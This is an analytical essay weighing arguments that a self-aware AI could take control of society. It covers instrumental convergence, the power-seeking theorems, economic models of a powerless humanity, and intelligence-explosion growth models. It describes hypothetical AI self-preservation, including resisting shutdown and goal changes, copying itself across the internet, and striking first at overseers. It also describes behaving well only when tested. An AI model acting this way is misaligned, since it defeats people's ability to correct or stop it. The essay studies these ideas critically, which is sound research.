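# Could a Self-Aware AI Take Control of Human Society and Its Robots? The Arguments and the Evidence

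## What the claim says and where it came from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain enough power to override human decisions about society, and people cannot reverse it. In a popular version of the idea, an AI improves itself, becomes self-aware along the way, and soon afterwards can govern humanity and command the robots people have built. The idea dates back to at least 1863, and for most of its history it appeared mainly in satire, theatre and film. Since the 2010s, scientists and technology executives have debated it seriously. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. A year later, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

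### The five steps

In its popular form the claim is hard to accept or reject, because it runs several claims together. It comes apart into five steps:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people, perhaps by improving itself.
2. It has a motive to take control.
3. It gains money, computing power and human helpers.
4. It gains physical force, through robots or through people who act for it, and it can keep its own machines running.
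5. People fail to notice, or fail to stop it.

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. If the process speeds up with each round, the result is an intelligence explosion. The usual worry about motive is a misaligned system, which pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The step about force involves two problems that are easy to confuse, winning a fight and then keeping power stations and chip factories going without human staff. The last step concerns human oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system does, to correct it and to stop it.

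Evidence for one step of the claim is not evidence for the others. A high score in a mathematics competition is evidence about an AI's capability but not its motives, and a count of factory robots is evidence about only part of the physical force available to it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) base their analysis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* on this separation. They ask for a separate argument for every transition between a first failure and a permanent catastrophe, so that an exceptional result on a mental task isn't mistaken for proof of the whole route.

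Separating the steps matters because two people who differ moderately about each one can differ greatly about the conclusion. The probability of a takeover by this route is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the steps before it. With invented figures for the five steps, the product is about 59% if each probability is 90%, and about 3% if each is 50%.

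The steps are not independent, however. An AI far more capable than people would presumably also find it easier to earn money and escape notice, so estimating each step in isolation and then multiplying gives too low a number. The calculation also leaves out other routes to a similar end, including deliberate misuse of AI by people. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal multiplication of risk factors because different routes depend on different factors.

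For oversight they offer a piece of shorthand, the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as the authors concede, so nobody can currently compute G. They also warn that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

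### What a model and an agent are

Most of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers (the weights) that a computer uses to calculate how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a text. In training, a program adjusts the weights to improve these predictions on a very large amount of text. Developers then train the model further, using human judgements of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and works through problems. To produce an answer, the computer picks a word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, sometimes thousands of times. The weights normally stay fixed during this process. They are stored in a file, so a company with enough hardware can run many copies of the model at once.

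An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. It consists of a model and a surrounding program. The model outputs a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This loop repeats until the task ends. An agent has no body unless somebody connects it to one. What it can do depends on the tools and accounts that people give it and on any security weaknesses it can exploit in the computers it can reach.

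Agents like today's would more likely do research and engineering that goes into training a successor than rewrite their own minds while running, as computers do in films. Somebody would have to buy the hardware for that training and supply it with power. The successor would be a different file from the system that did the work, so it is a bit loose to say that an AI improves "itself".

### Two meanings of self-awareness

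The popular claim also depends on the term "self-aware", which is even looser. It can mean either phenomenal consciousness (having subjective experiences) or functional self-awareness (having accurate information about oneself and using it, with or without experience).

A robot vacuum cleaner has functional self-awareness on a very small scale. It tracks its position on a map and its battery charge, and it returns to its dock before the battery runs out. Hardly anyone thinks it feels anything when its battery is low. Feeling can probably also exist without functional self-awareness, since a newborn baby presumably feels pain long before it has accurate beliefs about itself.

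The most important part of functional self-awareness for AI systems is situational awareness, which means knowing that one is an AI and whether the current task is a test or real use. An agent that could reliably tell tests from real use might behave well in every test and differently afterwards, which would directly weaken oversight. It would not need subjective experience to do this.

Sienicki and Sienicki take the same view of catastrophic risk in general. They argue that AI could cause harm without the assumptions built into the story of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators. A system's effects depend on what it can do, what people permit it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. This conceptual argument is sound as far as it goes. It establishes that consciousness is not necessary for disaster, but leaves open whether consciousness, if it arose, would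 change what a system pursues.

### Takeover, extinction and gradual disempowerment

Disempowerment means that humanity loses real influence over its future, whether AI systems seize control or people gradually hand it over. A takeover is a form of disempowerment in which AI systems can permanently override human decisions. People may survive disempowerment, and could even live comfortably under a takeover.

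Extinction is a much stronger claim. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. They also distinguish a third outcome, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people remain alive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable future. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption is not nearly enough to establish any of these outcomes.

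Gradual disempowerment may involve no disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to decide, and eventually have no realistic way back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment. A finance ministry that lets software draft its budget keeps its power as long as its staff can reject the draft and write another, but begins to lose it once no one there knows how to write a budget.

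This gradual route largely skips the step about motive, because the AI systems need not be pursuing any goal. Proof that AI will never try to seize power would therefore refute the popular claim but not the gradual version. Evidence that people are coming to depend on AI is also of little help in judging whether any AI would try to take over.

### From Butler to Bostrom

The earliest well-known statement of the idea is closer to the gradual version. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. Butler was an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than animals or plants, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected humans to become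 to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man" without a war, and thought they would probably live better for it.

Butler also saw that machines needed people to fuel, repair and build them. Until machines could reproduce without help, he thought, their interests and ours would be inseparable. He still thought they were certain to gain supremacy eventually, because more people every day were spending their lives tending them. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. The letter to The Press is partly a joke, but that last point is a serious test of whether people could still reverse their dependence on machines.

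The robots in the claim go back to a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took the word from *robota*, forced labour. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh and sold by the thousand as cheap labour. Employers arm them against rebellious human workers, and governments then turn them into soldiers. A scientist secretly alters a few hundred to make them more human, and these lead a world revolt. One of them, Radius, says, "I want to be master over people." By then shareholders refuse to limit production, armies want more robots, and nobody dares to call for a halt.

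In the play, the robots gain a motive to revolt along with humanlike feeling, people give them the physical force to do it, and profit and rivalry keep people from stopping. The takeover also fails, in a sense. The robots kill everyone except one builder, then discover that they cannot make more robots because the formula has burned and the man they spared does not know it. Čapek saves them only through a miracle, in which two robots fall in love.

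The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, brought the idea to radio. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes two of his BBC broadcasts from 1951. In one, Turing said that humanity would feel humbled even if it could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He called the danger remote, though not astronomically so. In the other, he predicted that machines would soon outstrip human thought, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler reworked his letter.

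Commentators disagree about how literally Turing meant this. Some hear polite humour, others the recklessness of a Frankenstein. Gonçalves reads the remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their standing, but argues that Turing did believe such machines were possible. On any of these readings, the famous sentence lacks detail as a forecast. In the passages Gonçalves quotes, Turing explains why machines might become cleverer than people, but not why or how they would take control.

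I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument about self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he expected the first one to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks prescient now. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than people, but it does not settle how much harder each further improvement would be, a question researchers study with growth models.

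Good's conclusion that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make is widely quoted. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that writers usually cut Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good recommended building such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. According to Barrat, Good's longtime assistant recalled that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

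The idea of a moment of awakening came from fiction. Neither Turing's broadcasts nor Good's argument depended on it. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), engineers keep adding memory and processors to a lunar computer until it wakes up, and it then helps a human rebellion. In the darker and more familiar version, from *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war. The popular claim still resembles that scene, with growing intelligence, self-awareness and hostility arriving more or less together. Other films have no awakening. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American and a Soviet defence computer seize control of the world to carry out their instructions to prevent war.

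The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave that second kind of story a general form. He kept Good's intelligence explosion and based the machine's motive on instrumental convergence, the argument that many different goals would give a machine reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference. His standard illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if it hated no one and felt nothing, it would have reason to take control of the world's resources, since they could all become paperclips, and to prevent people from switching it off, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

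## Philosophical arguments about self-awareness and the motive to take control

Bostrom's paperclip machine has a reason to take control even though it feels nothing. According to the popular claim, a machine gains this motive when it becomes aware of itself. If that is right, people should watch for signs of consciousness, and a machine without experiences would be safe. Bostrom's argument implies that they should instead watch for a capable planner with the wrong goal.

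### Does consciousness supply a motive?

Natural selection favours self-protection whether or not an organism is conscious. Bacteria, for example, swim away from poisons, and few people think they feel anything. The animals that seem most clearly conscious also try hard to stay alive, but they all evolved, so their behaviour does not show that a machine would protect itself if it became conscious.

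If a machine learns that it exists and that its operators can shut it down, what it does about this depends on its goals, which that knowledge doesn't determine. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to end its own life. Such an agent has no reason to protect itself, and understanding its situation better would only help it die sooner.

Consciousness might matter indirectly. If a machine could feel pain, it would have something to avoid, which could count as a motive. That motive would not have to be survival, because shutdown would bring relief to a system that suffers while it runs.

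In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call it a common misconception that a misaligned AI could be a threat only if it were conscious. They argue that developers train AI systems to carry out ever more complex strategies, and that a strategy can work whether or not the system consciously strategises as people do. To illustrate harm without hostility, they borrow Stephen Hawking's example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

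Sienicki and Sienicki argue that ordinary language misleads people about the danger from AI. When a system plans or negotiates over many steps, people readily describe it with words such as ambition, fear or resentment, which makes the danger seem to depend on humanlike hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki don't conclude that every capable AI must seek power, since whether a system does so depends on how it works and on the constraints around it.

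The case that functional self-awareness matters is much stronger. A planner chooses actions by predicting their consequences. If its model of the world leaves out the computer it runs on, it predicts the same future whether or not somebody is about to unplug that computer, so it cannot plan to prevent this. Once the model includes the computer, the people who can unplug it, and the plan's dependence on it, the planner can consider protecting the computer as a step in its plan. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that goal-seeking systems would tend to model their own operation and then improve themselves.

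The popular story is partly right, because an AI can use self-knowledge to turn a reason for survival into a workable plan, even if the reason has to come from somewhere else. Laboratory tests can measure how much of this knowledge current models have, without settling whether the models are conscious.

### From almost any goal to power

The usual candidate for that other source is instrumental convergence. The argument has five premises:

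1. The system pursues some goal and can plan for it.
2. The goal could be almost anything, because being intelligent does not incline an agent to want one thing rather than another. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
3. For a wide range of goals and situations, certain things make success more likely. Bostrom lists survival, keeping the same goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
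4. A capable planner will therefore tend to pursue those things.
5. People can interfere with the system, and they hold resources it could use. If it is strong enough to take control cheaply, it has a reason to do so.

Bostrom's list includes keeping the same goal. The argument is that a system built to make paperclips can predict that it would stop making them if engineers gave it a new goal. That outcome is bad by the standard of its present goal, so the system has a reason to resist the change.

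In this argument, survival need not depend on any one machine. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of Omohundro's position, describes systems that copy themselves and spread the copies out, so that losing any one of them matters less. Each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence could send copies of itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

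Omohundro and Bostrom differ a little in how much they claim. Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, so he allows that careful design might do so. Bostrom wrote that existential catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. According to Gallow, Bostrom hedges most of his claims and never formulates a careful argument for that conclusion. Later writers have been more explicit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, attached probabilities to his premises.

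The fifth premise also involves a large assumption. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the argument but stipulate that the AI can dominate humanity. The argument therefore concerns what such a system would want to do, so it isn't evidence that anyone will build one. They call the argument credible rather than established, and think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

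Some people think the danger lies in the task itself, whatever agent carries it out. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, a post whose title rejects this view, quotes a thought experiment by Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk. He imagines picking at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, and says that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. This argument seems too quick, because an AI system does not pick its plans at random. Which successful plan it finds will depend on how it searches and on what else it has learned to prefer or avoid.

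### What the power-seeking theorem proves

For years the argument for the third and fourth premises was informal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. The model has states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

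They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect when it starts in state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The average is over many possible reward functions.

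Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

A simple hypothetical case shows how the proof gets from options to behaviour. An agent that cares only about where it ends up can go left, to permanent shutdown, or right, where it can settle in any of three states. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best of the four outcomes, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any state on the right makes going right the best move. There are three such swaps, so going right is optimal for three out of every four reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.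 This symmetry arises in many environments where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it.

The result is solid, but it applies only to environments with a finite number of states and to agents that already have an optimal policy, which no real system has in a world of any complexity. "Most reward functions" means most of the possible ones, whereas engineers deliberately train for particular ones. The measure of power is an average over goals, so it also depends on which goals are included. If the only goal included is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

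Power here means having options. An agent that avoids dead ends in a maze is seeking power in this sense, without taking anything from anyone. The theorem therefore gives good support to the idea that shutdown is a poor move for most goals, but much weaker support to the idea that conquest is a good one. The paper makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), no longer requires decisions to be optimal. It extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function, which brings the mathematics closer to real systems. The result still concerns the range of goals a system could have and does not show which goals training produces.

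### Do machines need evolved drives?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun are the best-known critics of this line of thought. Turner and colleagues cite work that each wrote with others when raising the possibility that the worry comes from treating machines like people. Evolution gave animals a fear of death and a drive to dominate because animals without them left fewer descendants. An engineer who wants a machine to fold proteins or answer letters doesn't need to add either.

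Defenders of instrumental convergence can accept all of this. In the fork example, the agent has no survival instinct and goes right because the outcome it wants is more often on that side. This answers the claim that a machine without evolved drives could have no reason to avoid shutdown, but not the more modest objection that engineers choose what they build and can train systems to accept shutdown. Omohundro allows for that possibility with his qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted."

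Competition between states may also lead to AI systems with some of the motives that evolution gave humans. Rendall and colleagues argue that states will want AI systems that serve their own interests, and that states which do not prioritize accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do. If so, some developers will have a reason to build in the motive to take control that Pinker and LeCun think they can leave out.

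### Will AI systems pursue goals consistently?

The first premise is ambiguous because "goal-directed" can mean several things, as Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of success, would have a reason to control nearly everything. But perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent is what Grace calls a pseudo-agent. These range from a thermostat, near one end, to a system towards the other end that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

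She mainly suggests that a system can be very useful without getting far along that range. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of "if this, then that" reflexes, which could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. An AI manager might likewise forecast sales and make plans, as a person trying to make Walmart profitable would, without wanting to reorganise the universe for Walmart's benefit. Buyers might even prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

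Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an agent can be inconsistent and still respond to incentives. They expect any highly general AI to plan, because planning is such a flexible way of solving problems, and a planner should notice that power is useful. Even a system that ran on rules of thumb would have learned them in training because they worked, and some rules that work may involve gaining power. They add that people are not perfect maximisers either, yet many would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely.

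The defenders seem to have a slightly stronger case on this point. Grace herself says that people, who are not very far along the range, are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. Her objection would carry more weight if the market were mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, as the text and image generators of 2022 did, but companies now sell agents that pursue an assigned task over many steps. Her point about quantity still stands. The pressures towards consistent goal-pursuit are finite, and nobody has measured how strong they are or how much consistent goal-pursuit a disaster would require.

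Grace's second objection is that an AI has a reason to take over the world only if it cares about results far enough in the future to justify the effort. Similarly, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend the time saving up for chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to build systems that do.

### Is power worth pursuing?

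Gallow disputes the step from the third premise to the fourth, because something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk.

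Gallow argues that anyone who replies that a superintelligence could get rich at little cost is already assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. That assumption is unjustified under the orthogonality thesis.

He then tests the thesis with decision theory. He assigns a random degree of desire to every way the world could turn out, without favouring any outcome, and asks which acts those desires would make rational. In a single decision between any two acts, each is equally likely to be the better choice. With three or more acts, there can be a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results usually has a middling expected value, because good and bad results average out, whereas an act with one certain result is more often the best available (and more often the worst). The bias can be slight. In one example with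 three acts, the probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow finds two more biases, one towards keeping the same desires and one towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such, and concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping the same desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals because an agent that drops a goal can no longer fail at it.

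Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply briefly to Gallow that most of his analysis concerns single decisions, while dangerous behaviour would unfold over a series of them. They add that what he says about series does not contradict instrumental convergence. Their point about single decisions is fair. But the bias towards keeping choices open arises in series of decisions, and Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any natural sense of the word.

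Gallow's conclusion is closer to the theorem than the titles of the two papers suggest, since Turner and colleagues also found a tendency to keep options open, which they called power. One remaining difference is that Gallow allows the agent to have desires about its own acts as well as their results. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take other people's resources. If goals can be this particular, general tendencies become weak. For an AI facing shutdown, though, keeping options open is nearly the same as staying in operation, and this case matters most for oversight.

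Both results also depend on treating goals as if they were chosen at random. Gallow assumes this for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Philosophical argument alone won't settle which goals training produces.

A related dispute is about how much power an AI would have reason to seek. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means for an act to promote a goal, and that the accounts he considers do not support the dangerous version. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present his case, extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. They reply that this depends on the goal, since "maximise pleasure", unlike "have fun tonight", has no limit in time or space. They expect developers to have strong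 incentives to build systems with such open-ended goals. They add that a fast enough system could pursue the most direct means to its goal and also seek power.

An AI could gain a great deal of power without taking it from people. The philosopher Adam Bales discusses the connection between AI gaining power and people losing it in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues cite when they call it uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human ones. Gallow similarly argues that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, one party's gain is not necessarily the other's loss. The usual reply is that different goals require the same energy and materials. Grace observes that someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied until they run short of energy for the two projects.

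### Would a stronger party rule or trade?

Economists have long studied what happens when a strong party wants something that a weak one has. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies their models to four situations involving an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants as many paperclips as possible. To make them, the AI needs zinc, which people own.

| Situation | What the AI does | Condition |
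|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishment costs people less than the theft does |
| Nobody can punish it, but people can move to a rival AI | Takes a modest share | It cares enough about future income |
| There is no rival and no escape | Taxes people | It cares enough about future income |
| It has only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | It is willing to wait for delivery |

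The first result is the ordinary logic of law enforcement. A threat of punishment deters only if people would really carry it out, so an AI could get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing. In the second situation people respond to robbery by moving their production elsewhere. In the third, which follows the economist Mancur Olson's account of dictators, they can't leave, but they have little reason to produce more zinc if the AI takes all of it. The same inequality decides both cases:

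δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gets by taking everything now, s is what it gets in each later period after taking everything, and T is what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience. With invented values of 100 for S, 10 for s and 40 for T, the AI spares people if δ is at least 0.67, meaning that it values income in the next period at least two-thirds as much as income now.

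In the fourth situation, people protect themselves by producing only enough for their own needs. Theft then yields almost nothing, and an AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it before people produce it. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and working on something else. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient.

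The model is a useful corrective to the assumption that a stronger party always destroys a weaker one, but it depends entirely on people producing something the AI can't get more easily without them. In the inequality, s is the AI's payoff after the robbery, which would be higher if robots could take over much of the zinc mining. If s is 30, the AI must have a δ of at least 0.86 to spare people, and once s reaches 40, no amount of patience is enough. Butler made an early version of the same point when he remarked that machines need people to fuel and repair them.

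Thompson answers with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at everything, its time might be worth more on interstellar engineering, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. People could therefore still do something useful, but their output might be worth less to the AI than the land and energy they use, which would give it a reason to remove them. If an AI needs nothing from people but harms them in passing, Thompson suggests bribing it, though it is hard to see what people could offer an agent that wants nothing they have.

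An AI that taxes everyone forever, with nobody able to stop it, has taken over. People keep control only where they can punish theft. Thompson extends the third case to slavery and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. His results therefore bear mainly on whether people would survive a takeover and how they would live, and much less on whether one would happen.

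Thompson's view of patience raises a problem for proposals to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals. Grace's chess player example suggests that a short horizon removes the reason to gather power. In Thompson's model, a short horizon makes an already powerful AI more destructive, since future human output means little to it. Both can be right, because short-term goals would help before an AI has the power to take what it wants but could make things worse afterwards.

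The period before it has that power may be the most dangerous. People who can punish an AI can usually shut it down too, which gives it a reason to disable them first. Rendall and colleagues argue that if people fear the AI will gain an advantage over them and the AI expects to be shut down, both may have an incentive to attack first, even if both would rather cooperate. Thompson's first case understates this danger because the AI in the model can only trade or steal and cannot attack the people who enforce the rules.

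## Models of how fast an AI could improve itself

People can punish an AI or shut it down only while it is too weak to stop them, and how long that lasts depends partly on how fast AI improves. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how much harder each improvement would be than the one before, and later modellers have mostly tried to work that out.

The simplest models concern software efficiency, which is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Software efficiency rose quickly even when people did nearly all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the time needed to train a model to the standard of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between GPT-2's release in 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months.

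AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips or earning money to buy more. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops and treats the software loop as the classic case. The software loop needs no new factories, so it could presumably run fastest.

### The simplest model

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on better software and run on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. Suppose also that every doubling of the total research effort to date yields r doublings of efficiency.

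To double efficiency once more, the AI systems must raise that total by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the systems now do research twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months (an invented figure), the next ones go as follows:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
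|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, since every doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. With r = 2, the second doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the first, but twice as much research gets done each month, so it takes less time. With r = 0.5, the second doubling takes four times as much research as the first. Efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount every year, so the AI keeps improving itself indefinitely without an explosion. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but in the model it follows only if r is greater than 1.

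If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, a quick way to estimate r is to divide the first rate by the second. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has roughly tripled every year, which puts r at 1, on the boundary. They take the growth of efficiency from a 2024 study of language models, and the growth of effort from staff numbers at the leading companies and the world's supply of AI chips.

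Other estimates of efficiency growth would raise or lower r. Cunningham and colleagues list one study in which efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if effort still tripled. In another, which covers only the first and largest stage of training, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year for the biggest models, which would make r about 0.8. The historical record is therefore compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

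In other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because ideas get harder to find. This is also true when r is 2, so the pattern alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. An explosion depends on whether the extra AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion and argues that their case rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". That criticism seems right for anyone who is confident of an explosion, given how easily the estimates of r cross the boundary. It is a weaker reason to expect no explosion, because the assumptions behind a slowdown are no better supported.

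Thorstad is also criticising a stronger claim than r > 1, namely that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Greater efficiency might not produce that increase in intelligence. If software becomes a thousand times more efficient, the same chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the same researcher, but each copy is no more intelligent than before. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a labour explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI systems could also use their time to find ways of becoming more intelligent.

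There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### Scarce computing power

Researchers usually have to train AI models with a new training method to find out whether it works, which takes computing power as well as thought. The simplest model of self-improvement includes only the thought. Whether leaving out computing power matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

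Imagine that AI supplies a hundred times as much thinking while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. The extra thinking might make up for the missing experiments, because researchers could design smaller tests and discard bad ideas sooner. Or the good ideas might just pile up, waiting for a computer. Economists often describe both possibilities with one formula:

effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

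K is computing power for experiments, L is thinking (by people or AI), and γ is the weight of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). With equal weights and fixed computing power, research effort grows by these factors:

| σ | 100 times the thinking | 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | about 30 | about 2,550 |

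In the first row, no amount of thinking can more than double research effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions under which self-improvement on fixed hardware would lead to an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1. If σ is below 1, each discovery must make the next one so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so they conclude that whether an explosion is possible depends almost entirely on σ.

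One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by increasing computing power per employee more than proportionally, the two are good substitutes. This approach put σ at 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

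They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Because those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

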